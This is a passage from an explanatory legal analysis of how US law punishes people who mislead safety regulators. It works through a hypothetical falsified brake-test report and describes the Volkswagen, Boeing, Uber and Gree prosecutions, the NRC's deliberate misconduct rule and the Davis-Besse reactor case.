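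Section 1519 can apply to an internal test log that never leaves the company, as long as someone falsified it to influence a federal matter. A person can commit the offense before any investigation begins by falsifying the log in contemplation of one. Section 1505 requires a proceeding that is already under way. Congress has defined "corruptly" in that section to include making a misleading statement or withholding information with an improper purpose, so section 1505 may cover some literally true answers that section 1001 does not.

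Section 30170 of the U.S. Code, *Criminal Penalties*, was meant to be the harshest law for people who mislead NHTSA. Congress passed it in 2000, after a series of deaths linked to Firestone tires. It carries a longer prison sentence but protects some people who correct their reports. A person avoids its penalties if she did not know, when she misled the agency, that an accident would kill or seriously injure someone as a result, and if she corrects the report within a reasonable time.

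Nobody had used the protection by 2023, when NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2023) stated that the agency had received no such corrections since issuing the rule for them in December 2000. Prosecutors do not seem to have used the penalty either. NHTSA's *Reports, Forms and Record Keeping Requirements* (2013) referred to "the lack of prosecutions under the statute to date" and predicted very few in the future. The evidence for later years is weaker. *Why Not Jail for National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) Crimes* (Pozzi, Pozzi and colleagues, 2021), a conference abstract sharply critical of the agency, reported "zero records" of a car manufacturer being imprisoned for crimes under the agency's jurisdiction, but that would not rule out a prosecution that ended without prison. The protection remains in force, and NHTSA (2026) accepted public comments on renewing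 its paperwork until August 26, 2026.

The law's design helps explain why prosecutors have neglected it. They must prove everything section 1001 requires, plus a specific intent to mislead and a defect that has already killed or seriously injured someone. They cannot open grand jury proceedings under it unless the Secretary of Transportation asks them to. Two years after passing it, Congress enacted section 1519, which has a longer maximum sentence for false records and none of these conditions.

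The protection for corrections is also narrow. To qualify, a person must sign a document that identifies each improper report and supplies the correct information, but the statute then protects her only from penalties "under this subsection". By its terms it does not protect her from an ordinary section 1001 charge, which carries up to five years in prison and which a later correction does not erase. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise her not to sign. NHTSA gave a simpler explanation in 2013, that the threat of prosecution was too remote to be a substantial motive for correcting a report. Incentive theory likewise predicts that a severe penalty has little effect when almost nobody expects to face it.

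### Four people and one false test report

Suppose a company wants a federal agency to approve an automatic braking system. The agency's form asks for the results of every test run, and the car passes a run if it stops within 30 meters. The car passed 33 of the company's 40 runs and failed 7. An engineer changed the stopping distance in one failed run from 31 meters to 29. A manager, who did not know about that change, left out the other six failures. A lawyer then changed "the car passed the 34 runs described below" to "the car passed all 34 runs conducted". An executive signed the report without reading it.

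The report went to a federal agency, so jurisdiction is clear. The report is also material because a system that passes every run is more likely to win approval than one that fails 7 times in 40. Even the engineer's two-meter change is material because it turned a failure into a pass, though changing a result from 24 meters to 22 might not be.

The engineer is the easiest to convict. He knew the figure was false, and if he meant it to go into the report, it does not matter that someone else submitted it. Prosecutors would still have to show that he knew his conduct was unlawful, perhaps with messages in which he discussed the agency's 30-meter limit. They could also charge him under section 1519 if he altered the figure to influence the agency's decision. The case would be much weaker if he changed the number only to impress his boss in an internal presentation and did not expect anyone to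 reuse it. If he honestly thought he was correcting a typing error, he committed no crime. He is also not responsible for the six missing failures if he reported them accurately to the manager.

The manager's draft was literally true as far as he knew, because he claimed success only in "the 34 runs described below". But the form required him to report every run, so he had a duty to disclose the failures, and prosecutors could charge him with concealment. They would look for an affirmative act, such as renumbering the remaining runs from 1 to 34 to hide the gaps. He might answer that he believed a faulty sensor had made the six failed runs invalid. A jury would want to know whether he recorded that reason at the time, and whether he also discarded passing runs with the same fault. If the form had required only "representative results", he would be much harder to convict.

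The lawyer wrote the sentence that is most plainly false, but she may be innocent. If she thought the company had conducted only 34 runs, she did not know her edit was untrue. If she had asked the manager whether there were other runs and he had lied, he could be guilty of causing her to put a false statement in the report. If she knew about the six failures, being a lawyer would not protect her, because Section 1001 exempts what lawyers submit to judges in court cases but not what they submit to agencies. The case would be harder if she had seen an email about "the six bad runs", suspected the report was incomplete, and told the manager not to send her the test log. A jury could then find that she was willfully blind.

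The executive was careless, and perhaps reckless, but neither is enough to convict her. That would change if the head of testing had warned her that the report omitted failures and she had left it unread so that she could deny knowing. If the line above her signature stated that she had personally reviewed the report, she also made a separate false statement, because she certainly knew she had not reviewed it. Prosecutors would still have to prove that that statement was material and that she knew signing it was unlawful, but they would not have to prove that she knew about the omitted brake failures.

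With slightly different facts, all four could be innocent even though the report was just as false. Suppose the engineer mistakenly believed that 31 was a typing error, the manager sincerely believed the sensor was faulty, the lawyer thought there had been only 34 runs, and the executive signed a form that did not mention any review. A technician who knew the sensor was working would also be innocent if he neither saw the report nor learned why the manager had left out the six runs.

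## Prosecutions of engineers and executives who misled regulators

Federal juries have convicted engineers under section 1001, as in the Davis-Besse nuclear case. But in the best-known technology cases of the past decade, prosecutors mostly relied on other charges, such as conspiracy, fraud, obstruction or failure to report a hazard, and no one in this table was convicted under section 1001.

| Person | Alleged conduct | Charges decided | Outcome |
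|---|---|---|---|
| James Liang, Volkswagen engineer | Helped build software that cheated emissions tests, and helped colleagues lie about it | Conspiracy to defraud the US, commit wire fraud and violate the Clean Air Act | Pleaded guilty; 40 months in prison, $200,000 fine |
| Oliver Schmidt, Volkswagen manager | Hid the software from US regulators | The same kind of conspiracy, plus a Clean Air Act violation | Pleaded guilty; 84 months in prison, $400,000 penalty |
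| Four former Volkswagen managers in Germany | Took part in selling the manipulated cars | Fraud | Convicted in 2025; two prison terms and two suspended sentences, under appeal |
| Mark Forkner, Boeing chief technical pilot | Hid a change in flight-control software from the aviation regulator | Wire fraud | Acquitted in 2022 |
| Joe Sullivan, Uber security chief | Hid a data breach from the consumer-protection regulator | Obstruction, and concealing a felony | Convicted in 2022; three years' probation, $50,000 fine; upheld in 2025 |
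| Charley Loh and Simon Chu, Gree USA executives | Did not promptly report a fire hazard | Failure to report under the Consumer Product Safety Act | Convicted in 2023; more than three years in prison each |

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen sold hundreds of thousands of diesel cars in the United States with a *defeat device*, software that detected when a car was undergoing the standard emissions test. On the road, it reduced many of the emission controls, and the cars sometimes emitted nitrogen oxides at 30 times the US limit.

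Around 2006, Liang and his colleagues in Germany realized that they could not design a diesel engine that met the US standards, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy*. They designed the defeat device instead, and Liang calibrated it to recognize the US tests. He moved to California in 2008 to help launch the cars. For more than eight years, Volkswagen employees met with federal and California regulators to get each new model year certified, and told them that the cars complied. Liang attended some of these meetings.

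According to the department, it was mainly Liang's co-conspirators who lied at the meetings and signed the false certifications. A charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States covers an agreement to interfere with an agency's work by deceit, so prosecutors did not have to identify a specific false statement by Liang. He pleaded guilty to one conspiracy count and cooperated. Amwal Al Ghad's *Volkswagen engineer sentenced to 40-month prison term in diesel case* (2017) reported that Judge Sean Cox fined him ten times what prosecutors had asked for and said he hoped the punishment would deter other engineers and executives.

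Schmidt, who had run Volkswagen's US environment and engineering office, joined much later. He first learned of the defeat device in the summer of 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Senior Manager Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison*. By then regulators were asking why the cars polluted so much more on the road than in tests. Schmidt discussed with colleagues how to answer without admitting to the defeat device. In August, on management's instructions, he met regulators twice to seek approval for more diesel cars, and did not tell them the real reason for the high emissions.

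Schmidt's sentence was more than twice as long as Liang's, although Schmidt took part in the deception for only a few months and Liang for years. One reason is that Liang had cooperated, and the court said it took this into account. Schmidt also pleaded guilty to two counts, with maximum terms of five and two years, and Cox imposed the full seven years. Fortune (2017) reported that Cox called Schmidt a "key conspirator" who had seen a chance to advance in the company.

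On May 26, 2025, a German court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers of fraud in the sale of the cars. The case concerned the company's customers rather than its statements to regulators. Jens Hadler, who had led diesel-engine development, received four and a half years in prison, and Hanno Jelden, a former top engineer, received two years and seven months, Claims Journal reported. Heinz-Jakob Neusser, the highest-ranking of the four, received a suspended sentence of one year and three months. The court put the total damage at about 2.1 billion euros but did not hold all four equally responsible for it.

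The fourth man, a former department head, had been the first Volkswagen employee to admit the fraud to US authorities, according to dpa-AFX's *Urteil zur Dieselaffäre* (2025). The court gave him a suspended sentence of one year and ten months. His avoiding prison may give employees in a similar position some encouragement to confess, though he was still convicted.

None of the four convictions is final. The last major trial in the Braunschweig cases opened on November 24, 2026, against six former managers and employees, and the court has scheduled more than 150 hearing dates through December 2028, according to Knauth (2026, *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen*). Prosecutors accuse the six, among other things, of knowing about the defeat device and failing in their duty to stop the company from making and selling the cars. The six are presumed innocent. This accusation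 does not depend on what any of them told a regulator, so it can also apply to managers who made no statements to regulators.

### The case against Mark Forkner

Boeing equipped its 737 MAX with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the plane's nose down. A single faulty sensor could trigger it, and it was active in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. Forkner was the only Boeing employee prosecutors charged.

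His title was chief technical pilot, but he flew simulators rather than the plane and was not an engineer. His job included telling a group within the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) how the MAX differed from the previous 737, so that the group could decide how much training pilots needed. Requiring simulator practice instead of a short computer course could have cost Boeing up to $1 million per plane, CBS News reported.

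Boeing's engineers designed MCAS to activate only at high speeds, in conditions that pilots would rarely encounter. In March 2016 they expanded it to low speeds. The indictment alleged that Forkner learned of the expansion around November 2016 and kept it from the FAA. The agency then deleted all mention of MCAS from its report on the plane, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*. As a result, the manuals used by pilots at US airlines didn't mention MCAS.

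Both sides agreed that Forkner had not given the FAA this information, and the main question at trial was whether he had it himself. *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*, a Seattle Times article carried by AviationPros, describes how the defense answered each of the prosecutors' two main pieces of evidence.

In a late-night chat with his deputy in November 2016, Forkner described what looked like MCAS activating at low speed in a simulator, and wrote, "So I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)." Read literally, this meant that he had unknowingly told the FAA something untrue, which is a mistake rather than a lie, though it looked like a confession to the public. The chat could help convict him only if it showed that he understood the real design from then on and still kept quiet.

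Forkner's defense argued that he had seen only a simulator fault. Its sole witness, the Boeing test pilot and engineer Barry St. Germain, testified that Forkner had reported a malfunction at the time. St. Germain had tested the simulator and had the fault fixed. He said the real MCAS could not have activated in the flight conditions being simulated.

The second piece of evidence was testimony from David Loffing, a senior Boeing engineer, that Forkner had called him after the simulator session to ask whether MCAS now worked at low speed, and that he had said yes. If the jury believed Loffing, Forkner knew about the expansion to low speed. But Forkner's lawyers pointed out that no email, text or memo recorded the call. They also showed that the engineering department had repeatedly sent Forkner's group an outdated document that described MCAS without the expansion.

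Stacey Klein, Forkner's counterpart at the FAA, testified that Forkner repeatedly told her pilots would never encounter the conditions in which MCAS activates. "He lied," she said. Her testimony could show what he had told her and whether it was true, but not what he knew when he said it. The jury acquitted him in less than two hours.

Prosecutors originally brought two counts of making false statements about an aircraft part and four of wire fraud. Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the first two counts in February 2022 because MCAS is software, which the statute's definition of a part does not cover, as AVweb's *Two Charges Against Former Boeing 737 Max Chief Technical Pilot Dismissed* reported. A section 1001 charge would have avoided that problem, but prosecutors would still have had to prove knowledge.

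The wire fraud counts concerned the airlines rather than the FAA, so prosecutors had to connect what Forkner withheld from a regulator to a scheme to obtain money from Boeing's customers. They relied on an expansive "right to control" theory, according to New York Law Journal's *Jury Rejects Wire Fraud Charges in Boeing Crash Prosecution* (2022). Under that theory, depriving someone of information they need to decide how to spend their money can count as fraud. The Supreme Court rejected the theory in *Ciminelli v. United States* in 2023, so a conviction that rested on it might not have survived an appeal.

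In a January 2021 deferred prosecution agreement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA, and agreed to a criminal fine of $244 million as part of a larger settlement. A jury later acquitted one of those pilots, and prosecutors never charged the other. The government then asked to drop the case against Boeing, partly because of the risks of a trial. Judge O'Connor called the argument about trial risks "unserious" because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession, The Texas Lawbook reported. He nevertheless concluded that he had to grant the request, and dismissed the case in November 2025. The litigation continued in an appeals court, which issued an amended opinion in May 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Boeing Company*.

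### The case against Joe Sullivan

Sullivan became Uber's chief security officer in 2015, while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating the company over a 2014 data breach. In a formal demand for information, the FTC asked Uber about any other unauthorized access to users' personal data. Sullivan helped with Uber's responses, took part in a presentation to the agency, and on November 4, 2016, testified under oath about the company's security practices.

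Ten days later, hackers emailed him to say they had broken into Uber's systems. They had copied records of about 57 million riders and drivers, including some 600,000 driver's license numbers. They used a method similar to the one in the 2014 breach, so the new breach was clearly relevant to the FTC's investigation.

Sullivan's team paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through Uber's bug bounty program, which normally rewards researchers who report security flaws. In return, the hackers signed nondisclosure agreements that falsely stated they had not taken or stored any data. Sullivan told his staff to keep the matter tightly controlled. He kept working with the lawyers handling the FTC inquiry but did not tell them about the breach. When a new chief executive asked about the breach in 2017, Sullivan edited a draft summary to remove the fact that the hackers had taken personal data. Uber's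 new management learned the truth through its own investigation and disclosed the breach that November.

In October 2022, a jury convicted Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, of obstructing an FTC proceeding and of *misprision of a felony*, which means knowing that someone else has committed a felony and actively concealing it. Neither offense required prosecutors to show that his sworn testimony to the FTC was false. He learned of Uber's 2016 data breach only after he testified, and he was convicted for hiding it from the agency while it was still investigating.

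His lawyers argued that he had relied on an in-house lawyer who worked on the response, and that others at Uber knew what had happened. On appeal, they also argued that the nondisclosure agreements had retroactively authorized the hackers' access, so there was no felony to conceal. The appeals court rejected this argument and upheld both convictions in March 2025.

### Why one jury acquitted and the other convicted

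Forkner could plausibly say he did not know the crucial fact, because engineers elsewhere in Boeing had changed the software and the official document his group received was out of date. Sullivan could not claim ignorance, since the hackers wrote to him directly and he supervised the response. He could argue only about his intent and what he thought he had to disclose.

The regulators' questions mattered too. The FTC had asked Uber specifically about other breaches, and Sullivan had worked on the answers. Forkner had a broad responsibility to tell the FAA about differences between two aircraft, which left more room to argue about whether he had to include a particular detail. If the FAA had required a written answer to "At what speeds can MCAS activate?", updated after every design change, Boeing would have had to ask someone who knew. Forkner might then have given a correct answer, or left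 a much clearer record of a false one.

The documentary evidence was also weaker against Forkner than against Sullivan. Forkner's chat was ambiguous, and there was no written record of the most important conversation. In Sullivan's case, the nondisclosure agreements contained a statement his team knew was false, and his edits to the summary removed the facts that would have alarmed its reader. Prosecutors could use these documents to show concealment without relying on one colleague's memory.

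This result is uncomfortable for anyone who wants companies to keep good records, because an undocumented phone call helped Forkner and would have helped him just as much if he had been guilty. But the written report of a simulator fault and the outdated engineering document also helped him. An innocent person who expects to be questioned years later has good reason to want complete records, provided he trusts a jury to read a careless chat message fairly.

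### Failing to report, and the choice of charge

The Gree case involved a failure to report more than false statements. Loh was chief executive and Chu was chief administrative officer of Gree USA, which sold dehumidifiers made by its Chinese parent company. By September 2012 they had received reports of the machines overheating and catching fire. US law requires a company to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission immediately when it learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, but Gree waited for months. In November 2023 a Los Angeles jury convicted both men of failing to report, the first convictions of individuals under that provision.

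The offense was failing to report a hazard, so prosecutors did not have to identify a false statement in a report. They did have to prove that the executives knew of the hazard and that their failure to report it was willful. A duty like this works best when the event that triggers it is easy to recognize, and a dehumidifier fire is easier to recognize than a gradual decline in a product's reliability.

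In 2019, prosecutors charged Emanuele Palma, a Fiat Chrysler manager who worked on diesel emissions, with conspiracy, Clean Air Act violations, wire fraud and making false statements. They alleged that he helped calibrate engines to pass emissions tests and misled regulators about how the emissions controls worked. Fiat Chrysler's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2022 and agreed to pay about $300 million.

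In 2023 prosecutors charged three former executives of Magellan Diagnostics, a maker of blood tests for lead poisoning, including its chief executive and its head of regulatory affairs. The indictment alleged that they hid from customers and the Food and Drug Administration a malfunction that made lead levels look lower than they were. The charges included wire fraud, conspiracy to defraud the agency, and selling misbranded medical devices. Magellan pleaded guilty in 2024 as part of a $42 million settlement. The indictment does not prove what the individual executives did.

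Like the obstruction laws, these charges give prosecutors options that section 1001 does not. Wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison. Conspiracy covers people who helped with a deception but left others to make the false statements, and a failure-to-report offense covers silence before any investigation begins. But to prove wire fraud, prosecutors must show a scheme to obtain money or property, and a duty to report may depend on contested judgments about how serious a hazard is. In the Forkner case, prosecutors had to prove a fraud against airlines and still had to prove that he knew the truth.

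### The scapegoat objection

Many of these defendants, or their lawyers, said they were taking the blame for decisions made above them or elsewhere in the company. Forkner's case best supports this claim. He was not responsible for the design of MCAS, which was the main cause of the crashes. Other people at Boeing knew about the low-speed expansion, and none of them alerted the FAA to its significance. Richard Reed, a former FAA safety engineer, told the Seattle Times that Forkner was "certainly not innocent" but a scapegoat, a small part of a much larger machine. Boeing's 2021 agreement cleared its senior management.

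In Braunschweig, all four defendants described themselves as scapegoats, and the presiding judge, Christian Schütz, partly agreed. He said that many people had developed the engines within a very hierarchical system, and that some who had played key roles had not been charged. The court still convicted the four because other people's guilt did not change what each of them had known.

The case of Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive until 2015, shows how hard it is to prosecute top executives. US prosecutors indicted him in 2018, but Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States. His German trial began in September 2024 and stopped after a few days because he had an accident. According to *VW-Dieselskandal* (Knauth, 2026), the court has since provisionally halted the case because he is unfit to stand trial. He denies any criminal responsibility. Liang and Schmidt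 were easier to prosecute, partly because Liang lived in California and the FBI arrested Schmidt in Florida.

Executives may also escape most of the financial cost. Volkswagen attributed about 300 million euros of damage to Rupert Stadler, the former head of its Audi brand, but settled with him for 4.1 million in 2021, according to Tageblatt's *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef* (2026). Volkswagen's shareholders approved the settlement, but an appeals court in Celle ruled it ineffective in October 2026, according to ntv's *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler* (2026). Stadler may therefore still have to pay more.

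Specialists are often the people who most clearly know that a statement is false, which is the main reply to the scapegoat objection. Liang calibrated the defeat device himself. Schmidt knew why emissions were high when he met with regulators, and he avoided telling them. An executive several levels up may have set an impossible target without learning how engineers met it. That may be morally worse, but it is much harder to prove as a crime, so prosecutors would often convict nobody if they could convict only the most powerful person involved.

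This reply is convincing in Schmidt's case, because he could have refused to mislead the regulators, although he might have lost his job. It is less convincing in Forkner's, because he worked closely with the regulator but was not close to the design. When a company separates regulatory work from design, as Cruise did, the person who speaks to the regulator is the easiest to accuse of lying. The objection applies poorly to Sullivan, a senior executive who ran the concealment himself, although he had told Uber's chief executive about the breach and prosecutors did not charge the chief executive.

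Prosecutors sometimes work upward by offering leniency to junior employees who testify against their superiors. Liang's cooperation fits this pattern, but the method can produce unreliable testimony. Schütz complained that witnesses in Braunschweig had deliberately given inaccurate or vague evidence, some because they had been involved themselves, and that one had shamelessly lied to the court. Prosecutors had dropped some related cases in return for payments, which raised suspicions that witnesses were giving convenient testimony to protect themselves. Personal liability may make people more careful about lying to a regulator, but also less willing to explain how a lie happened once it comes to light.

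### How often individuals face charges

*The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), by the law professor Brandon Garrett, covers roughly 300 federal criminal cases that companies settled through deferred prosecution or non-prosecution agreements between 2001 and 2014. Prosecutors charged individual officers or employees in only about a third of these cases, and few of those charged were chief executives. The Cruise and GM settlements, with no individual charges, were therefore typical.

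Garrett's figure covers many kinds of corporate crime, including bribery and accounting fraud, so the rate for false statements to safety regulators could be higher or lower. When prosecutors charge no individuals, it may be because knowledge was spread across the company and no one person knew enough to be guilty. They may also have accepted the company's money and cooperation in place of a difficult trial. Prosecutors rarely explain in detail why they declined to charge someone, so outsiders can seldom tell which happened.

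Prosecutions cover only the lies that someone detected. Volkswagen deceived US regulators for more than eight years, and they began asking questions only after an independent study measured the cars' emissions on the road. Without that study, people outside the company might never have learned what Liang had done. The known cases probably overrepresent lies that could be checked with independent measurements and people who wrote incriminating messages. A false statement about an internal test that only the company can run is less likely to be discovered.

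These cases also cannot establish whether prosecution deters anyone. The possibility of prison did not stop Volkswagen's engineers, but an engineer at another company who refused to falsify a test because she feared prison would leave no court record. Fiat Chrysler's case involved similar conduct at a rival carmaker, but it does not settle the question because the cars were from the 2014 to 2016 model years and Cox did not sentence Liang until August 2017.

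## The nuclear regulator's rule against deliberate misconduct

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not need a jury trial to punish someone who misleads it. Its deliberate misconduct rule, in force since 1991, lets it bar an individual from nuclear work for years, sometimes before any hearing. The rule's best-known use involved false statements about a corroding reactor in Ohio. A federal jury convicted a manager, but the NRC's own judges later cleared him.

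### What the rule prohibits

The version of the rule for nuclear power plants is section 50.5 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Deliberate misconduct* (1998). It covers companies that hold or have applied for an NRC license, and their employees. Contractors, suppliers, consultants and their employees are also covered if they knowingly provide goods or services for the licensed work. People can break the rule without holding a license themselves, so it applies to a consultant who drafts part of an application as well as to a plant manager.

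The rule first prohibits deliberate misconduct that causes a company to violate an NRC requirement, or would have if nobody had detected it. The misconduct must be intentional, and the person must know either that it would cause such a violation or that it breaks a procedure, contract or policy of the company or a contractor. A technician who knowingly skips an inspection that his employer's procedures require can therefore break the rule without having read the NRC's regulations, as long as skipping it also puts his employer in violation of them.

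The second prohibition bars people from deliberately submitting information they know to be "incomplete or inaccurate in some respect material to the NRC". It applies to information given to the NRC or to a license holder, an applicant or one of their contractors. If the braking engineer in the earlier example had worked at a nuclear plant, he would have broken this rule when he gave the altered figure to his own company, provided that the figure mattered to the NRC. Prosecutors using section 1001, by contrast, would have had to connect his lie to a federal matter. Because the rule expressly covers incomplete information, the NRC does not have to find a "trick, scheme, or device" behind an omission.

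Honest mistakes fall outside both prohibitions. When the NRC extended the rule in the 1990s, one utility worried that preliminary data sent to support a phone call might look like misconduct if the data later proved wrong. The NRC replied in *Final Rule* (Callan, 1997) that it would not treat information as deliberate misconduct if the sender acknowledged that it was incomplete, offered it in good faith and based it on the best information available. Without that assurance, the safest course would be to send nothing until every figure was final.

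### Why the NRC adopted the rule and narrowed it

Before 1991 the NRC acted mainly against the companies that held licenses. It could order a plant to remove an employee, but the employee could then find work at another plant without the NRC or the new employer knowing about the misconduct. Former employers often didn't disclose it because they feared lawsuits. The NRC described this problem in its 1990 proposal for the rule (Evans (2002), in *Background Information*).

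The 1990 draft would have covered *careless disregard*, meaning reckless indifference to whether conduct broke a requirement. The NRC considered blinding oneself to a violation a form of careless disregard. Commenters objected that this broad rule would discourage people from working in the industry, and the final rule covered only deliberate acts. The final rule also added the separate prohibition on false information. The commission predicted that the narrower rule would cover about the same conduct as criminal law, according to the NRC's *Deliberate Misconduct Rule and Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness* (2014).

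The agency did not expect to use the rule often. In its 1990 proposal, it forecast fewer than five actions a year against unlicensed individuals, at a time when it was handling more than a hundred significant enforcement actions a year in total. When it explained the final rule, it promised sanctions "only in a very few significant or egregious cases". Ginsberg (2014) reminded the agency of this promise in *NEI Comments on Proposed Changes to Deliberate Misconduct and Immediate Effectives Rules*, written on behalf of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association.

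The 1991 rule covered only license holders and people who worked for them. A company that used false data to obtain some other approval, such as a certificate for a spent-fuel cask, might have escaped the rule because its conduct put no license holder in violation. In 1998 the NRC extended the rule to applicants, to holders of certificates and similar approvals, and to their employees and contractors. The Nuclear Energy Institute argued that this exceeded the agency's legal authority, but other commenters generally supported it.

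The NRC has since included the rule in Part 53, its framework for licensing new reactors. Section 53.050 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Deliberate misconduct*, uses nearly the same words but also covers companies seeking approval or certification of a standard reactor design. This addition suits an industry in which a startup may make its most important safety claims before anyone has a license to build.

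Section 50.5 still had its 1998 wording in June 2026, although the NRC was rewriting many of its other regulations under a presidential order of May 2025. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists several rulemakings that affect Part 50, but none has deliberate misconduct in its title. Power Magazine reported that in July 2026 the agency proposed 17 further changes across Parts 2, 50, 52, 53 and others, on subjects such as siting, quality assurance and emergency preparedness. The order called for final rules by November 2026, so Section 50.5 could still be amended.

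### From investigation to appeal

A case usually begins with the NRC's Office of Investigations, which can interview witnesses under oath and refer suspected crimes to the Department of Justice. The enforcement staff then decide whether to act against the individual. They can issue a notice of violation, with or without a civil penalty, or an order restricting the person's work.

An order can bar someone from all NRC-licensed activities for a fixed period or until they complete training. It can also require them to tell future employers about the order, or to notify the NRC when they return to nuclear work. When the NRC proposed the rule, it planned to send every power-reactor company a list of restricted individuals twice a year. Someone who violates an order risks a civil penalty or prosecution.

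According to the 1990 proposal, the staff would consider a person's rank, what he gained, how closely he was supervised, the consequences for safety, and whether he admitted the misconduct. The agency's enforcement policy at the time also ruled out action against an individual whose improper conduct resulted from management failures. This partly answered the scapegoat objection, though it depended on the staff recognizing those failures.

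The NRC can make an order effective immediately if the violation was willful or if public health and safety require it. The person subject to the order can ask for a hearing within 20 days, and can separately ask to have the order suspended in the meantime. An Atomic Safety and Licensing Board generally has to decide that second request within 15 days. The NRC staff need only "adequate evidence" at that stage, but at the full hearing they must show that the misconduct more likely than not occurred. The losing side can appeal to the NRC's commissioners, and the individual can then go to a federal appeals court.

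### Who the NRC has acted against

The NRC lists its significant actions against individuals by surname in *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Individuals*. The page for B has ten people, and the page for R has two. The actions date from 2013 to 2025, and some are based on rules other than the one against deliberate misconduct.

| Conduct | People | Their positions |
|---|---|---|
| Giving false information or falsifying records | 2 | Reactor operator; employee of a testing company |
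| Resuming reactor duty without touring the plant or reviewing all handover procedures | 3 | Reactor operators at the same plant |
| Browsing the internet while on watch | 1 | Reactor operator |
| Misusing radiography equipment or working without the required license | 2 | Employee of a testing company; owner of a radiography company |
| Planning an armored-car robbery, or failing to report the plan | 2 | Senior reactor operators at the same plant |
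| Breaking security or radiation-safety requirements | 2 | Assembler at an enrichment plant; radiation safety officer at a cardiology practice |

Twelve people in nine incidents are too few to estimate a national total or a yearly rate. But the cases were chosen arbitrarily, by surname, and they look very different from the prosecutions of Volkswagen managers or Uber's security chief. Most of these people operated reactors or handled equipment. Only the owner of the radiography company ran a business, and none of the twelve was an executive of a power company.

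Only two of the twelve cases centered on false information, and neither involved a company's report to the NRC about the safety of its plant. In one, a reactor operator gave his employer medical information that he knew was incomplete and inaccurate. In the other, Martin Ramos falsified calibration certificates for test equipment that nuclear plants used. A criminal court had already barred Ramos from NRC-licensed work for two years, so the NRC took no further action.

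The list may understate the rule's use against managers, since a larger sample could include some. It may also reflect which kinds of cases the NRC can prove more easily. A computer log can show that an operator visited forbidden websites, but a misleading safety report may have passed through a dozen people.

### The Davis-Besse reactor

In 2001, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company ran Davis-Besse, a nuclear power plant near Oak Harbor, Ohio. A thick steel lid called the reactor vessel head covers the plant's reactor. Sixty-nine nozzles pass through the head, and most of them carry the mechanisms that move the control rods. The reactor's cooling water contains boric acid, which can eat away the steel if it leaks.

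Operators at other plants had found cracks in such nozzles. On August 3, 2001, the NRC asked all plants of this type to describe their past inspections and anything that had limited them. It also wanted the more vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by December 31. To meet that deadline, Davis-Besse would have had to shut down before its refueling outage, planned for the next spring.

Workers had seen boric acid on the head at Davis-Besse for years. It could have come from leaking flanges, which are joints above the head, or from cracks in the nozzles, which would mean the reactor's pressure boundary had failed. To tell the difference, someone had to clean the head and look at the bare metal. The plant's staff had never managed to do this completely, partly because they had to work through small openings called mouseholes.

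Prasoon Goyal, a senior engineer, had inspected the head in 1996. He wrote at the time that he could examine only about 50% to 60% of it, and that the remaining deposits made it hard to tell a leaking flange from a leaking nozzle. The NRC (2006) quoted his report in its order against him.

By the fall of 2001 his superiors had similar information about the most recent inspection, in 2000. Steven Moffitt, the plant's technical services director, had received a memo in June stating that boron leakage had prevented a detailed inspection of the nozzles. An engineer told him that workers had cleaned about 80% of the head. In September a contractor Moffitt had hired reported that deposits "of considerable depth" remained at the top.

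The company gave the NRC a more reassuring account. On a conference call on October 3, one of Moffitt's subordinates said that workers had inspected 100% of the head in 2000, but that some areas had been inaccessible. In slides for an October 11 briefing, the company stated that the inspections had found no leakage from the nozzles. In a written response on October 17, it described "a whole head visual inspection" in each of the last three refueling outages and reported that it had viewed 65 of the 69 nozzles in 1996, 50 in 1998 and 45 in 2000.

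A careful reader of the response could tell that 24 nozzles had not been viewed in 2000. But the response attributed a flange leak to all 24, when the company believed that only five flanges were leaking. The NRC (2006) also alleged that workers had viewed fewer nozzles than the company claimed. The response disclosed a limitation but gave a false reason not to worry about it, which is harder to catch than a plain omission because the regulator appears to have received the bad news already.

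Partly because of these statements, the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. On March 6, workers found a cavity in the head about 5 to 7 inches long and 4 to 5 inches wide. Boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving a stainless-steel lining about a quarter of an inch thick to hold in the cooling water. The NRC later concluded that it would probably have ordered an immediate shutdown if it had known the truth the previous fall.

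### Penalties for the company and its employees

The NRC fined the company $5.45 million in 2005. In January 2006 the company agreed to pay another $28 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which it accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the agency. These penalties were far larger than the roughly $2.1 million that Cruise paid, and the authorities also pursued individuals, which they did not do in the Cruise case.

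The NRC had already barred Andrew Siemaszko, a systems engineer, for five years. On January 4, 2006, it issued immediately effective orders against four more former employees. Moffitt and David Geisen, the manager of design engineering, received five-year bans, and Goyal received a one-year ban. The fourth employee was Dale Miller, a compliance supervisor. These orders contained the staff's allegations, and the NRC issued them without first holding a hearing.

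According to the order against Goyal, he knew from his own 1996 inspection that the October 17 response was wrong and approved it anyway. Moffitt also approved it, and took part in the call and the briefing. The difference in their bans fits the factors the NRC listed in 1990, since Moffitt ranked higher and allegedly allowed several misleading statements.

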